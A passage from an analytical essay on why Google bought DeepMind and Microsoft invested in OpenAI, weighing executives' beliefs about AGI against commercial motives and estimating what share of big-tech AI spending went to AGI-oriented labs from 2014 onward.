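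Page may have been that kind of believer. Metz and colleagues describe an argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015, in which Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines and that the best of many competing intelligences would win. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". The argument took place 18 months after the purchase, but it fits what Page had been saying about AI since 2000. He was plainly not acting on the warnings about AI, because he rejected them when Musk raised them. The people who feared AGI were on DeepMind's side of the negotiation, and their fear led to the ethics board.

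Mallaby also reports that Patrick Pichette, Google's finance chief, compared AI with atomic energy. The comparison is notable because finance chiefs are supposed to be hard to impress, and it suggests that Page was not the only senior person at Google who thought AI could be momentous. But Pichette could have thought AI was as powerful and dangerous as atomic energy without expecting a machine to match a human mind.

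### Facebook's higher offer

Fortune reports that Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Mark Zuckerberg. Metz and colleagues report more specifically that Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout but would not accept their conditions. A bigger payout for the founders doesn't necessarily mean a higher offer for the whole company. TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014) quotes Efrati's sources as saying that the talks with Facebook were serious in late 2013 and that it was unclear why they had failed.

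Mallaby describes a dinner where Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI. This counted against Facebook with Demis Hassabis, who had spent his career preparing to build AGI. Zuckerberg was serious enough about virtual reality that, two months after Google bought DeepMind, Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, which made virtual reality headsets.

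The two bids offer a rough test of whether interest in DeepMind depended on a leader's belief in AGI. Page had talked about AI as Google's ultimate aim for more than a decade, while Zuckerberg seems to have seen it as one promising technology among several. Both wanted to buy DeepMind, and Zuckerberg was willing to pay its founders more. So a company didn't need a leader with Page's beliefs to make a large offer for DeepMind.

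The comparison is imperfect. If Zuckerberg knew that Google was bidding, his offer may partly have reflected Page's enthusiasm, although Zuckerberg was also hiring Yann LeCun that year and had his own use for deep learning experts. The story of the dinner comes from an account centred on Demis Hassabis, who turned Zuckerberg down. Zuckerberg could also have been excited about 3D printing and still believed in AGI.

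Belief in AGI clearly mattered on the seller's side. Hassabis accepted a smaller payout in return for computing power and conditions on AGI, so his belief probably made DeepMind cheaper. The founders' belief was also the reason DeepMind existed. Without it, the dozen experts might have stayed at universities or joined Google and Facebook one at a time. In this sense, even Zuckerberg's bid depended indirectly on belief in AGI, though not his own.

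### Why Google kept paying

DeepMind went on losing money. In 2017 it billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, £54 million for its services. According to Hodson, DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone that year and lost £282 million. The loss was about $365 million, or 0.3% of Alphabet's revenue of roughly $111 billion. Its size depended partly on what Alphabet chose to pay for DeepMind's work.

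The best-known service was a system for cooling Google's data centres. Hodson writes that in 2016 DeepMind claimed to have cut Google's energy bill by 40%, but DeepMind's announcement concerned only the energy used for cooling. Suppose Google spent $500 million a year on electricity for its data centres, a tenth of it on cooling. Cutting the whole bill by 40% would save $200 million a year, but cutting the cooling bill by 40% at every site would save only $20 million, about a twentieth of DeepMind's loss in 2017. Some insiders doubted even the cooling claim, because Google had used algorithms to run its data centres efficiently long before it bought DeepMind. One Google employee told Hodson that DeepMind just wanted publicity so that it could claim to add some value.

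Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, put Google Fiber, an internet service, on hold once it became clear that the investment would take decades to pay back. AI researchers wondered privately whether she would do the same to DeepMind.

Page's sympathy for DeepMind was one reason Google might not close it. DeepMind was also good for Google's reputation at a time when critics were accusing the company of invading privacy and spreading fake news. More than 200 million people watched its AlphaGo program beat a Go champion in 2016. Many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, so closing it could have sent them to Facebook or Apple. Keeping DeepMind open cost 0.3% of Google's revenue, which might have been a reasonable price to avoid losing them to competitors.

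Google let Hassabis put large teams on Go, the computer game StarCraft and the structure of proteins. If it had only wanted to keep experts away from its rivals, it could have assigned them to search and advertising. Google also gave its own Brain researchers considerable freedom, but DeepMind had more, for longer, and with a stated aim of AGI. Page's belief in AGI explains this freedom better than it explains the purchase.

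### The failed attempt to leave

Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders tried to shield DeepMind from corporate interference. For several years he worked unsuccessfully to separate it from Google, or at least to get Google to let it operate independently. Google increased its control during those years. In November 2018 it absorbed DeepMind Health, which made software to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had also delayed the founders' earn-outs by two years.

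A spin-off could have relieved Alphabet of hundreds of millions of pounds in yearly losses. Alphabet's decision to keep DeepMind shows that it valued the lab at more than those losses, but it may have valued the staff and their inventions rather than the prospect of AGI. Its growing reluctance to give up control suggests that it had come to value DeepMind more. In 2014 Google had been willing to promise an outside board control of a technology that few people expected soon. After DeepMind's methods produced AlphaGo, Google would have seemed to be giving up more by keeping that promise. No internal document confirms this explanation, but it fits the order of events better than the idea that Google as a whole had believed in AGI from the start.

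In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. He told Fortune that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He now described the lab as the "engine room" for Google's products. DeepMind had thus become commercially central nine years after the purchase, through language models that nobody had in mind in 2014. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down from running the lab and added the title of Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, would answer to Sundar Pichai as a senior vice-president. Three engineers said in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) that losing a separate chief executive meant Google was absorbing the lab a little further.

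### Witnesses who spoke a decade later

Most of the evidence that AGI motivated Google comes from accounts given years later. Hodson wrote in 2019, Metz and colleagues in 2023, and Mallaby's book and Hassabis's interview with Fortune date from 2026. The reports of January 2014 mostly explained the purchase by talent and by products such as search. The exception is the ethics board, which Efrati reported on the day the news broke. This pattern could have arisen because ChatGPT changed how people remembered the past, or because executives did believe in AGI in 2014 but kept quiet about it, since it still sounded like science fiction.

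At least one of the later memories is wrong. Hassabis told Fortune that AlphaGo's match had helped lead to the creation of OpenAI, whose founders watched it and "wanted a piece of that action". But they founded OpenAI in late 2015, and the match took place in March 2016. He also recalled telling Page that DeepMind might turn out to be the most important acquisition Google had ever made. He may well have said so, but he was selling the company at the time, so the remark is poor evidence of what Google believed.

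If Page had cared only about products, someone, most likely Facebook or Google itself, would probably still have bought DeepMind in 2014 or soon after for hundreds of millions. Page's belief may have raised the price, though scarce talent and a rival's bid could explain all of it. His belief probably had a larger effect on DeepMind's research. Zuckerberg had refused the conditions that protected that research, and Facebook already had a use for deep learning in its News Feed. If Facebook had bought DeepMind, many of the same researchers might have spent the following years predicting what people would click on.

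## Why did Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019?

Microsoft was using deep learning in its products long before it invested in OpenAI, the San Francisco lab that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015 to build AGI. Microsoft had bid for Geoffrey Hinton's team in 2012, and it employed machine learning specialists in speech recognition, computer vision and Bing search. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote in a June 2019 email that these specialists were very smart but that their deep learning teams were very small and their ambitions constrained (*Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella and Scott, 2019). A month later Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which wasn't yet selling a product.

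Two lawsuits have made Microsoft's decision to invest better documented than anything Google, Baidu, Facebook or Nvidia did. Executives wrote many of the documents before the deal.

### A discount in return for publicity

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed OpenAI within hours of its launch. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked colleagues, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had named Amazon Web Services as a donor. Microsoft's five-year-old cloud business, Azure, was trying to catch up with Amazon's, and Nadella complained that Amazon had "sneaked in there".

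Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016, as that contract neared its end, Microsoft offered $60 million of computing for the same price. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that OpenAI paid $0.24 an hour for a graphics chip, while Azure's list price was $1.15. Microsoft projected a loss of $15 million over three years, and OpenAI then used the computing about twice as fast as planned.

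Microsoft accepted the loss in exchange for publicity. In a slide deck from August 2016, its staff hoped for "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics-chip service, and customers among developers and start-ups who had never used Azure. Musk made this harder because he would accept the deal only if Microsoft kept it out of its marketing, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). When the emails first came out, GeekWire reported that Musk had approved revised terms from Altman and added that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool would be worth far more than $50 million.

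### The $300 million request

OpenAI was training programs to play Dota 2, a computer game for two teams of five. In June 2017 Musk asked Nadella for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips. That August, after one of OpenAI's programs won a simpler version of the game, Altman asked Microsoft to help with the full version. He wanted computing worth about $300 million at list prices and said OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much". He promised Nadella "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

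Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was prepared to accept a modest loss as a marketing expense. His team put the loss at about $150 million, and he told Nadella that this ruled out the deal. The estimate is roughly consistent with the 2016 deal, in which OpenAI was to pay $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million. Providing that computing would therefore have cost Microsoft about $25 million, or 42% of the list price. At that rate, $300 million of computing would cost $125 million to provide. Zander's higher figure implies higher costs and hardly any payment from OpenAI.

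Windows Central quotes Zander as willing to go ahead only if the deal would bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently. Microsoft's publicity staff also objected, because they had understood from Nadella that the company didn't want to promote "machines beating humans". Zander thought they were taking this too literally.

Altman came back with a smaller proposal, in which OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for more support for the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of Azure credits that OpenAI wanted. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud instead.

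### What the executives thought of AGI in January 2018

Nadella raised the subject again on 10 January 2018. He told his colleagues that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs, a claim Nadella neither endorsed nor dismissed. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or customers, but complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware and learning nothing from the work. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) also quotes him as writing that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead.

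Scott replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had also seen no immediate breakthrough. Both men doubted that AGI would come soon, and neither wrote that it was impossible. But neither thought it was worth paying for yet, so they lacked belief in AGI.

Scott also complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and that the deal had done little for Microsoft's brand. The weak branding benefit is unsurprising given Musk's attitude to marketing.

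The best argument for funding OpenAI was the risk of losing it to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would do this and then produce a big innovation that it shared with Microsoft's competitor. He thought Microsoft should be convinced, before walking away, that OpenAI would create nothing that gave its cloud partner a unique advantage. Even someone who gave OpenAI only a small chance of success could accept this argument, because a deal would insure Microsoft against that outcome. At this stage, though, fear of a rival was not enough to get tens of millions of dollars approved. Tanzer told Altman that he was having trouble finding anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal.

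Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, brought up the danger of AI. He had suggested to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, that they work together on AI that extended human intellect instead of beating people. The conversation was friendly, but Horvitz sensed little interest. He told his colleagues he suspected OpenAI had taken up Dota out of "a need to show how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted people to worry about AI's power.

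Horvitz was guessing at somebody else's motives, and Shum offered a different guess, that Altman wanted to beat human champions because DeepMind had. If Horvitz was right, Musk's fear of AI influenced which projects OpenAI chose. Mentioning that fear did not help the request at Microsoft, because Horvitz used it to explain why OpenAI didn't want the collaboration Microsoft would have liked, and the publicity staff were already wary of machines defeating people. It probably did little harm either, because Zander had rejected the large request on cost five months earlier.

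### What changed by June 2019

Microsoft had objected to the earlier deals because it got almost nothing back. That began to change in March 2018, when Scott learned that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm. He wrote to Nadella that he wondered whether the big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine they had paid to gather talent for a "closed, for profit thing". According to GeekWire's report of his 2026 testimony, he also worried that talks would be "a big distraction", because OpenAI had just left Azure for Google.

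Later that year, Scott learned over dinner with Altman that OpenAI was raising $500 million through a new "capped profit" company, whose investors could earn a return up to a limit, and that Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member and OpenAI donor, was investing. Microsoft had previously been able only to give a discount and hope for publicity, but it could now ask for a share of the profits and a licence to the technology.

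The other change was at Google. On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of the AI labs while they competed over game-playing stunts. The labs had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Once he looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft, he got "very, very worried".

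His example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft could train it, Google had had a year to put it into products and move on to larger models.

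Scott could already see the effects in those products. On one of Microsoft's measures of how well competing search engines answered questions, Google Search had just jumped by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT. Gmail's automatic completion of sentences was becoming "scarily good". Microsoft competed with Google in both search and email, so Scott was making a case about products, and Microsoft was losing ground. He concluded that it was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

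Nadella forwarded the email that day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and wrote that it explained why he wanted to do the deal and why Microsoft would then "ensure our infra folks execute". He planned to improve Microsoft's own infrastructure as well as invest in OpenAI.

Scott and Hood formally asked the board for the $1 billion that month. In their memo, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and wrote in an appendix that "gaps in experience and talent" would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build its own programme. He also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer with demands large enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft had to build. Google's own researchers already gave it such a workload.

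Such a customer was worth having because training on thousands of chips creates problems that smaller jobs rarely face. Suppose a chip fails on average once in 1,000 days. A team training a model on 10 chips will see a failure about every 100 days and can start again. A team using 10,000 chips will see about ten failures a day, and will never finish unless its software constantly saves the work and moves it to other machines. The network connecting the chips also has to carry far more traffic. Bing's small teams would not have run into these problems, so Azure's engineers would not have learned to solve them until another customer asked for computers that size.

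Documents from 2018 and 2019 allow a rough comparison. In January 2018, OpenAI couldn't get $35 million to $50 million of credits from Microsoft, even though Musk's talk of AGI had reached Microsoft's chief executive. Seventeen months later, Microsoft approved a sum at least 20 times as large. By then, Google had improved its products with language models and OpenAI had started to offer investors a return. OpenAI's work had also moved towards language models, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. But no one at Microsoft is on record as changing their mind about how soon AGI would arrive.

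### What the money bought

Microsoft got exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, a commercial licence to its technology and an option to invest a second billion. Fortune (2019) reported that the two companies would also develop supercomputing technology together. Microsoft also got a veto over major changes to the capped-profit company, because these needed the approval of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%.

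OpenAI had introduced a cap on profits to protect its charitable mission. Hood wrote on 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, so she doubted that it was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to make far more from Azure revenue than from its capped share of the profits.

Her point about Azure also means that the investment cost Microsoft less than it appeared to. The estimates from 2016 and 2017 suggest that computing cost Microsoft very roughly half its list price. If OpenAI had spent the whole $1 billion on Azure at list prices, Microsoft would have got the money back as revenue and paid about $500 million to provide the computing. OpenAI surely got a discount and had other bills to pay, so the cost to Microsoft was probably higher than that. Even the full $1 billion was less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue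 that year, which was about $126 billion.

Gates opposed the deal. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build the technology itself. This matters for the counterfactual because Gates's plan would also have put money into deep learning. He and Scott disagreed about who should do the work, and Scott said Microsoft lacked the people.

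In the same deposition, Nadella said he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because they found its work on large language models more promising than other approaches. He said this after ChatGPT had shown that the choice was a good one. But the 2019 email partly supports him, since language models had changed Scott's mind about the labs.

### AGI in the announcement and the contract

The companies used much grander language when they announced the deal on 22 July 2019. Altman said the creation of AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history". Nadella spoke of "democratizing" AI and keeping safety at the centre. In the passages reporters have quoted from the private papers of the previous six weeks, Scott and Hood discuss Google, Azure, staff and profit caps, but don't forecast when AGI will arrive or what it would be worth to Microsoft.

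At the top of a term sheet from August 2018, OpenAI warned potential investors to regard an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Hood evidently did not see it that way, since she was comparing the cap with the value of public companies.

The contract also contained an AGI clause, under which Microsoft could lose access to later models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. Google had been in a similar position when it promised an ethics board control over DeepMind's AGI technology. A sceptic would have found the clause easy to accept. Suppose the licence was worth $5 billion to Microsoft over ten years, and OpenAI might declare AGI halfway through, which would cost Microsoft half of that. An executive who thought this had a 2% chance would put the expected loss at $50 million. At a 50% chance, the expected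 loss would be $1.25 billion, more than the whole investment. That Microsoft accepted the clause therefore suggests that its negotiators thought AGI unlikely during the contract, although a believer might also have agreed if the alternative was to leave OpenAI to Google or Amazon.

Microsoft took the clause more seriously once OpenAI's models had become the basis of its products. In October 2025 the two companies revised their agreement, and Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", according to a copy of the announcement at Boardroom Alpha. In 2026 they removed the clause that could have ended Microsoft's access, extended Microsoft's licence to 2032 and made it non-exclusive. These negotiations are evidence of Microsoft's view of AGI in 2025 and 2026, but very weak evidence of its view in 2019.

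### From $1 billion to $13 billion

Within six months of the first deal, the two companies had built a supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, a much larger language model. In October 2020, Altman told Musk in a text message that OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise". He wanted the money for AGI, but when he wrote to Microsoft the following February, during talks about the next investment, he promised to make the company "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Presumably he thought that was what Microsoft wanted to hear. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more.

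In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Nadella was considering investing another $10 billion in OpenAI. In an internal email, he warned that OpenAI could do to Microsoft what Microsoft had done to IBM. In the early 1980s, IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", according to GeekWire's report from the trial. He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to take scarce computers away from its own AI teams.

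Nadella therefore expected OpenAI's technology to become as important as the operating system had been to personal computers. Technology could become that important without matching people at most intellectual tasks. His testimony also means that part of what OpenAI received came from other AI work at Microsoft, so the partnership changed what the company spent money on as well as how much it spent.

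OpenAI's staff believed that Microsoft had attached a commercial test to its next investment. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, noted in 2022 that the goal people mentioned most inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered this necessary to justify up to $10 billion more. The account is third-hand, and Altman may have exaggerated the demand to motivate his staff. If the account is accurate, it fits the returns claim well. Revenue of $100 million couldn't repay $10 billion, but it would show that customers were willing to pay for the models, and an investor who was only waiting for AGI would have had little reason to ask for that evidence.

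In January 2023, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board the fullest financial forecast on record, a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. According to the testimony, the sum was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

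If Microsoft would get either $92 billion or nothing, its $13 billion investment would break even on average with a 14% chance of success (13 / 92 ≈ 0.14), before allowing for the years it had to wait. A board member could therefore think OpenAI would probably fail and still vote for the investment. But by January 2023 the board knew that ChatGPT had attracted millions of users, so the memo is weaker evidence of what Microsoft expected in 2019, or even in the summer of 2022, when the talks began.

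### How far to trust the papers

The exhibits GeekWire reviewed were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's claims that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission and that Microsoft had aided and abetted it in doing so. His lawyers had reason to look for emails about money, and little use for one in which a Microsoft executive said he sincerely hoped to help build AGI, so the exhibits could make Microsoft look more commercially motivated than it was.

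Redactions also limit this evidence. When GeekWire first reported Zander's refusal, the public copy of his email left out the figures, and the $150 million became public only with a later release. Scott's June 2019 email is more heavily redacted, with no readable text on the last two of its four pages. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, explains that it came out through a different case, the American government's antitrust suit against Google. Scott called the email "Thoughts on OpenAI", but most of the readable text is about Google. This may be because the people who prepared it for the antitrust case left in the parts about Google. Scott could have written about AGI in the redacted parts.

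The trial didn't settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Even a ruling on the merits would have been about OpenAI's duties as a charity, and the court would not have needed to decide whether Nadella believed in AGI.

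### Did Microsoft depend on other people's belief in AGI?

Microsoft's executives could have invested because of other people's belief in AGI without sharing it. Scott, who had dismissed that belief in January 2018, wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain interested him because of "the scale of their ambition", which was driving everything from the design of data centres and chips to networks, compilers and programming tools. Two of the three were AGI-oriented labs. If their ambition came from wanting to build AGI, that goal led them to build unusual infrastructure, first for games and then for language models. Google's products improved, Microsoft found that it couldn't keep up, and Nadella paid $1 billion to catch up. On this account, Microsoft's investment depended on the labs' belief in AGI.

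In 2019 Microsoft wanted a customer with a "frontier AI workload", one that needed more computing than any existing product could justify. OpenAI needed that much because its founders were trying to build AGI. Their belief in AGI was therefore useful to Microsoft even if nobody there shared it, because Microsoft could learn from supplying the computing.

There are good reasons to doubt part of this. Scott may not have meant AGI by "ambition". Later in the same email he wrote that the ambitions of Microsoft's own teams in Bing, vision and speech had been constrained, where he can only have meant the size of the models and systems they were trying to build. He was also recommending OpenAI to his superiors, so it suited him to credit the labs' success to their ambition. And at least some of the Google lead that frightened Scott came from commercial products. Google designed its first TPU because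 it feared the cost of voice search, and BERT quickly proved its worth in Google Search.

The $1 billion that went to OpenAI certainly depended on belief in AGI, because without it there would have been no OpenAI to invest in. Microsoft's total spending on deep learning depended on it much less. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Google would still have had BERT, and Nadella would probably have followed Gates's advice and built up Microsoft's own teams. Those teams had needed six months to train a model that Google had already described publicly, so Microsoft might have reached very large training runs a year or two later than it did. The delay could have been longer if nobody at Google had believed in AGI either, but only if Google needed believers to build language models that were already improving its search engine.

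## How much AI spending went to labs aiming at AGI, 2012 to 2024?

The $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI was a lot for a lab with no product, but little compared with what large companies were already spending on AI. AGI-oriented labs in general, meaning organisations whose stated purpose is to build AGI, also spent little by comparison. Their costs probably equalled 3% to 9% of the combined AI spending of Google, Facebook and Microsoft in 2017, and 8% to 22% in 2024. The ranges are wide because none of the three companies published its AI spending, so the totals are partly guesswork.

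### Three ways to divide the money

The share depends on what counts as spending on AGI. If we classify spending by organisation, we count everything an AGI-oriented lab spends and nothing that anyone else spends. DeepMind's work on cooling Google's data centres then counts as AGI spending, although it was meant to save electricity. FAIR's spending doesn't count, although LeCun hoped to build human-level AI there.

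Dividing by stated purpose reverses both results. It also requires deciding how to classify Google Brain, which had both general ambitions and commercial uses. Stated purposes are also easy to change. In its accounts for 2020, DeepMind said its mission was to "solve intelligence". DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, describes the mission as building AI responsibly and improving billions of people's lives. Taken literally, this change would mean that DeepMind had stopped aiming at AGI by 2023, the year Google put Demis Hassabis in charge of all its main AI research.

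The third way is to look at workload, or what the companies' computers ran. Workload figures are harder to embellish than a mission statement, but they cover only the types of neural network, not the reasons for running them. The same kind of language model can improve a search engine or serve as a step towards AGI.

Only the division by organisation comes with accounts, so it is the best starting point for an estimate in money.

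### What DeepMind and OpenAI spent

DeepMind, as a British company, has to file yearly accounts at Companies House, the public register. OpenAI began as an American charity, so it had to publish its tax returns.

| Year | DeepMind's costs | OpenAI's costs, as a charity |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | £38 million | Not yet founded |
| 2015 | £54 million | Founded in December |
| 2016 | £164 million | $11.2 million |
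| 2017 | £334 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | £568 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | £717 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | £780 million | $13.0 million |

The figures for 2014 and 2015 come from DeepMind (2016), and those for 2016 to 2019 come from its later accounts. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) gives the figure for 2020. OpenAI's tax return (2019) covers 2016 and 2017, and Civic Intelligence reproduces the totals for the later years.

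DeepMind's costs grew about twentyfold in six years, mostly because of pay. According to eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018), its wage bill, including pensions and travel, roughly doubled each year, from £105 million in 2016 to £400 million in 2018. The wage bill made up 60% to 70% of its costs.

DeepMind's costs are a better measure of AGI spending than its losses, because its revenue comes from other Alphabet companies. In 2020 DeepMind spent £63 million more than the year before, but it went from a £477 million loss to a £44 million profit because those companies' payments to it tripled to £826 million.

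A loan creates a similar problem. Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) reports that Google's Irish unit waived repayment of £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind had already spent the money on the salaries and computers in the table, so adding the waived loan to the yearly costs as new investment would count it twice.

The accounts become less useful after 2020. DeepMind's costs reached £1,254 million in 2021 and fell to £1,010 million in 2022. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes the fall to lower staff costs, including pay in shares, so the fall does not show that DeepMind did less research. Costs rose to £1,391 million in 2023.

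DeepMind reported total costs of £1,114 million for 2024, including £1,012 million for staff and related costs. That left £102 million for everything else, down from £564 million the year before. The £102 million is almost certainly too little to cover the computing for Google's largest models. DeepMind's own computing equipment had a book value of zero, because the machines it uses belong to Google. Analytics India Magazine noted after the 2020 accounts that there was no public information about what Google charged DeepMind for computing.

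The accounts also cover only one company, not all of what Google now calls Google DeepMind. According to the 2023 accounts, combining DeepMind and Google Brain had no impact on the company's operations, so the salaries of former Google Brain staff presumably stayed in Google's books.

OpenAI's tax returns stop being useful even earlier. In 2019 OpenAI moved its research into a new "capped profit" company, which didn't have to publish accounts, and the charity's costs fell by more than 90%. The charity's 2020 tax return shows that grants made up $10.3 million of the $10.9 million it spent on programmes. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* puts the charity's costs for 2024 at $7.78 million. In September 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI as a whole expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, which implies costs of nearly $9 billion, more than a thousand times the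 charity's costs.

Even OpenAI's early tax returns understate the computing it used. They leave out roughly $10 million a year, which is Microsoft's expected loss on the 2016 computing deal, adjusted for how quickly OpenAI used the computing.

OpenAI's spending in 2020 can only be estimated roughly. It surely spent at least as much as in 2018, when it spent about $50 million. If it had used up all of Microsoft's $1 billion in the 20 months before Microsoft's next investment, it would have spent $600 million a year. It had other investors, so it could have spent more than that, but it probably spent less.

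### How much did everyone else spend on AI?

The best-known total comes from Stanford University's yearly survey, the AI Index. Its 2025 edition put corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, nearly thirteen times the 2014 figure. But the total covers only deals, such as acquisitions, share sales and investments in start-ups. It omits what Google spends on its own engineers and chips, which was most of the investment in deep learning described so far.

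Adding up deals also counts the price of a company as research spending. Google paid around $650 million for DeepMind in 2014, but that money went to DeepMind's shareholders, and DeepMind spent only about $63 million that year. Valuations overstate spending even more. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, about 18 times its annual spending.

Research and development (R&D) budgets are a closer measure of this spending, and the large companies publish them. But Microsoft's R&D budget also pays for work on Windows and Office, and Google's for work on Android and phones. Capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is also too broad, because a company can use one data centre to store email, stream videos, rent computers to a bank and train a neural network. Adding R&D to capex also counts some machines twice, because capex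 includes the purchase of research computers and R&D includes part of their cost again as they lose value.

Partnerships between labs and cloud companies are another source of double counting. In Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised* (2019), Sam Altman stressed that Microsoft's $1 billion was cash and not just credit for its cloud service, Azure. But cash can return to Microsoft as cloud fees. Suppose OpenAI spent $600 million of it on Azure and $400 million on staff and other bills, and Microsoft spent $300 million on chips and electricity to provide the computing. Adding up the investment, the Azure bill and Microsoft's own costs would give $1.9 billion, but the staff, other bills, chips and electricity would cost only $700 million.

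### The calculation for 2017

The best year to examine in detail is 2017, because both labs still published their costs and DeepMind's accounts still included substantial costs besides staff. The R&D and capex figures come from the companies' annual reports, but the shares of that spending that went to AI are assumptions.

1. DeepMind spent £334 million, or about $431 million at $1.29 to the pound. OpenAI spent $28.7 million and received about $10 million of computing that Microsoft paid for. The total is about $470 million.
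2. Alphabet spent $16.6 billion on R&D, Microsoft $13.0 billion and Facebook $7.8 billion, which comes to $37.4 billion. If between 10% and 30% of that went to AI, it was between $3.7 billion and $11.2 billion.
3. The same companies had capex of about $28 billion. If between 5% and 15% was for AI, that adds between $1.4 billion and $4.2 billion.
4. Their AI spending was therefore between $5.1 billion and $15.4 billion.
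5. Dividing $470 million by these totals gives a share of between 3% and 9%.

The capex assumption is low because the companies bought few specialised chips in 2017. Nvidia's data-centre sales to all its customers were about $1.9 billion in the year to January 2018. But Google also made its own chips, and Facebook used ordinary processors to run AI models for its users, so Nvidia's sales aren't an upper limit on what the companies spent on AI hardware.

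The share would be lower if the total included Amazon, Apple, Baidu and thousands of smaller companies. It would be higher if we classified spending by each laboratory's stated purpose. Suppose two mixed laboratories, FAIR and Google Brain, cost $100 million and $300 million, and we count all of that as AGI spending. This would add almost as much as DeepMind and OpenAI spent, raising AGI spending from $470 million to $870 million and the share to between 6% and 17%.

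### The share in four years

The table uses the same method for other years. The assumed AI share of R&D rises from 3–10% in 2014 to 15–40% in 2020 and 25–50% in 2024. The assumed AI share of capex rises from 2–5% to 10–25% and then 40–70% in the same years.

| Year | AGI-oriented labs' costs | R&D of Alphabet, Facebook and Microsoft | Their capex | Their AI spending (assumed) | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
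| 2014 | $63 million | $24 billion | $18 billion | $1.1–3.3 billion | 2–6% |
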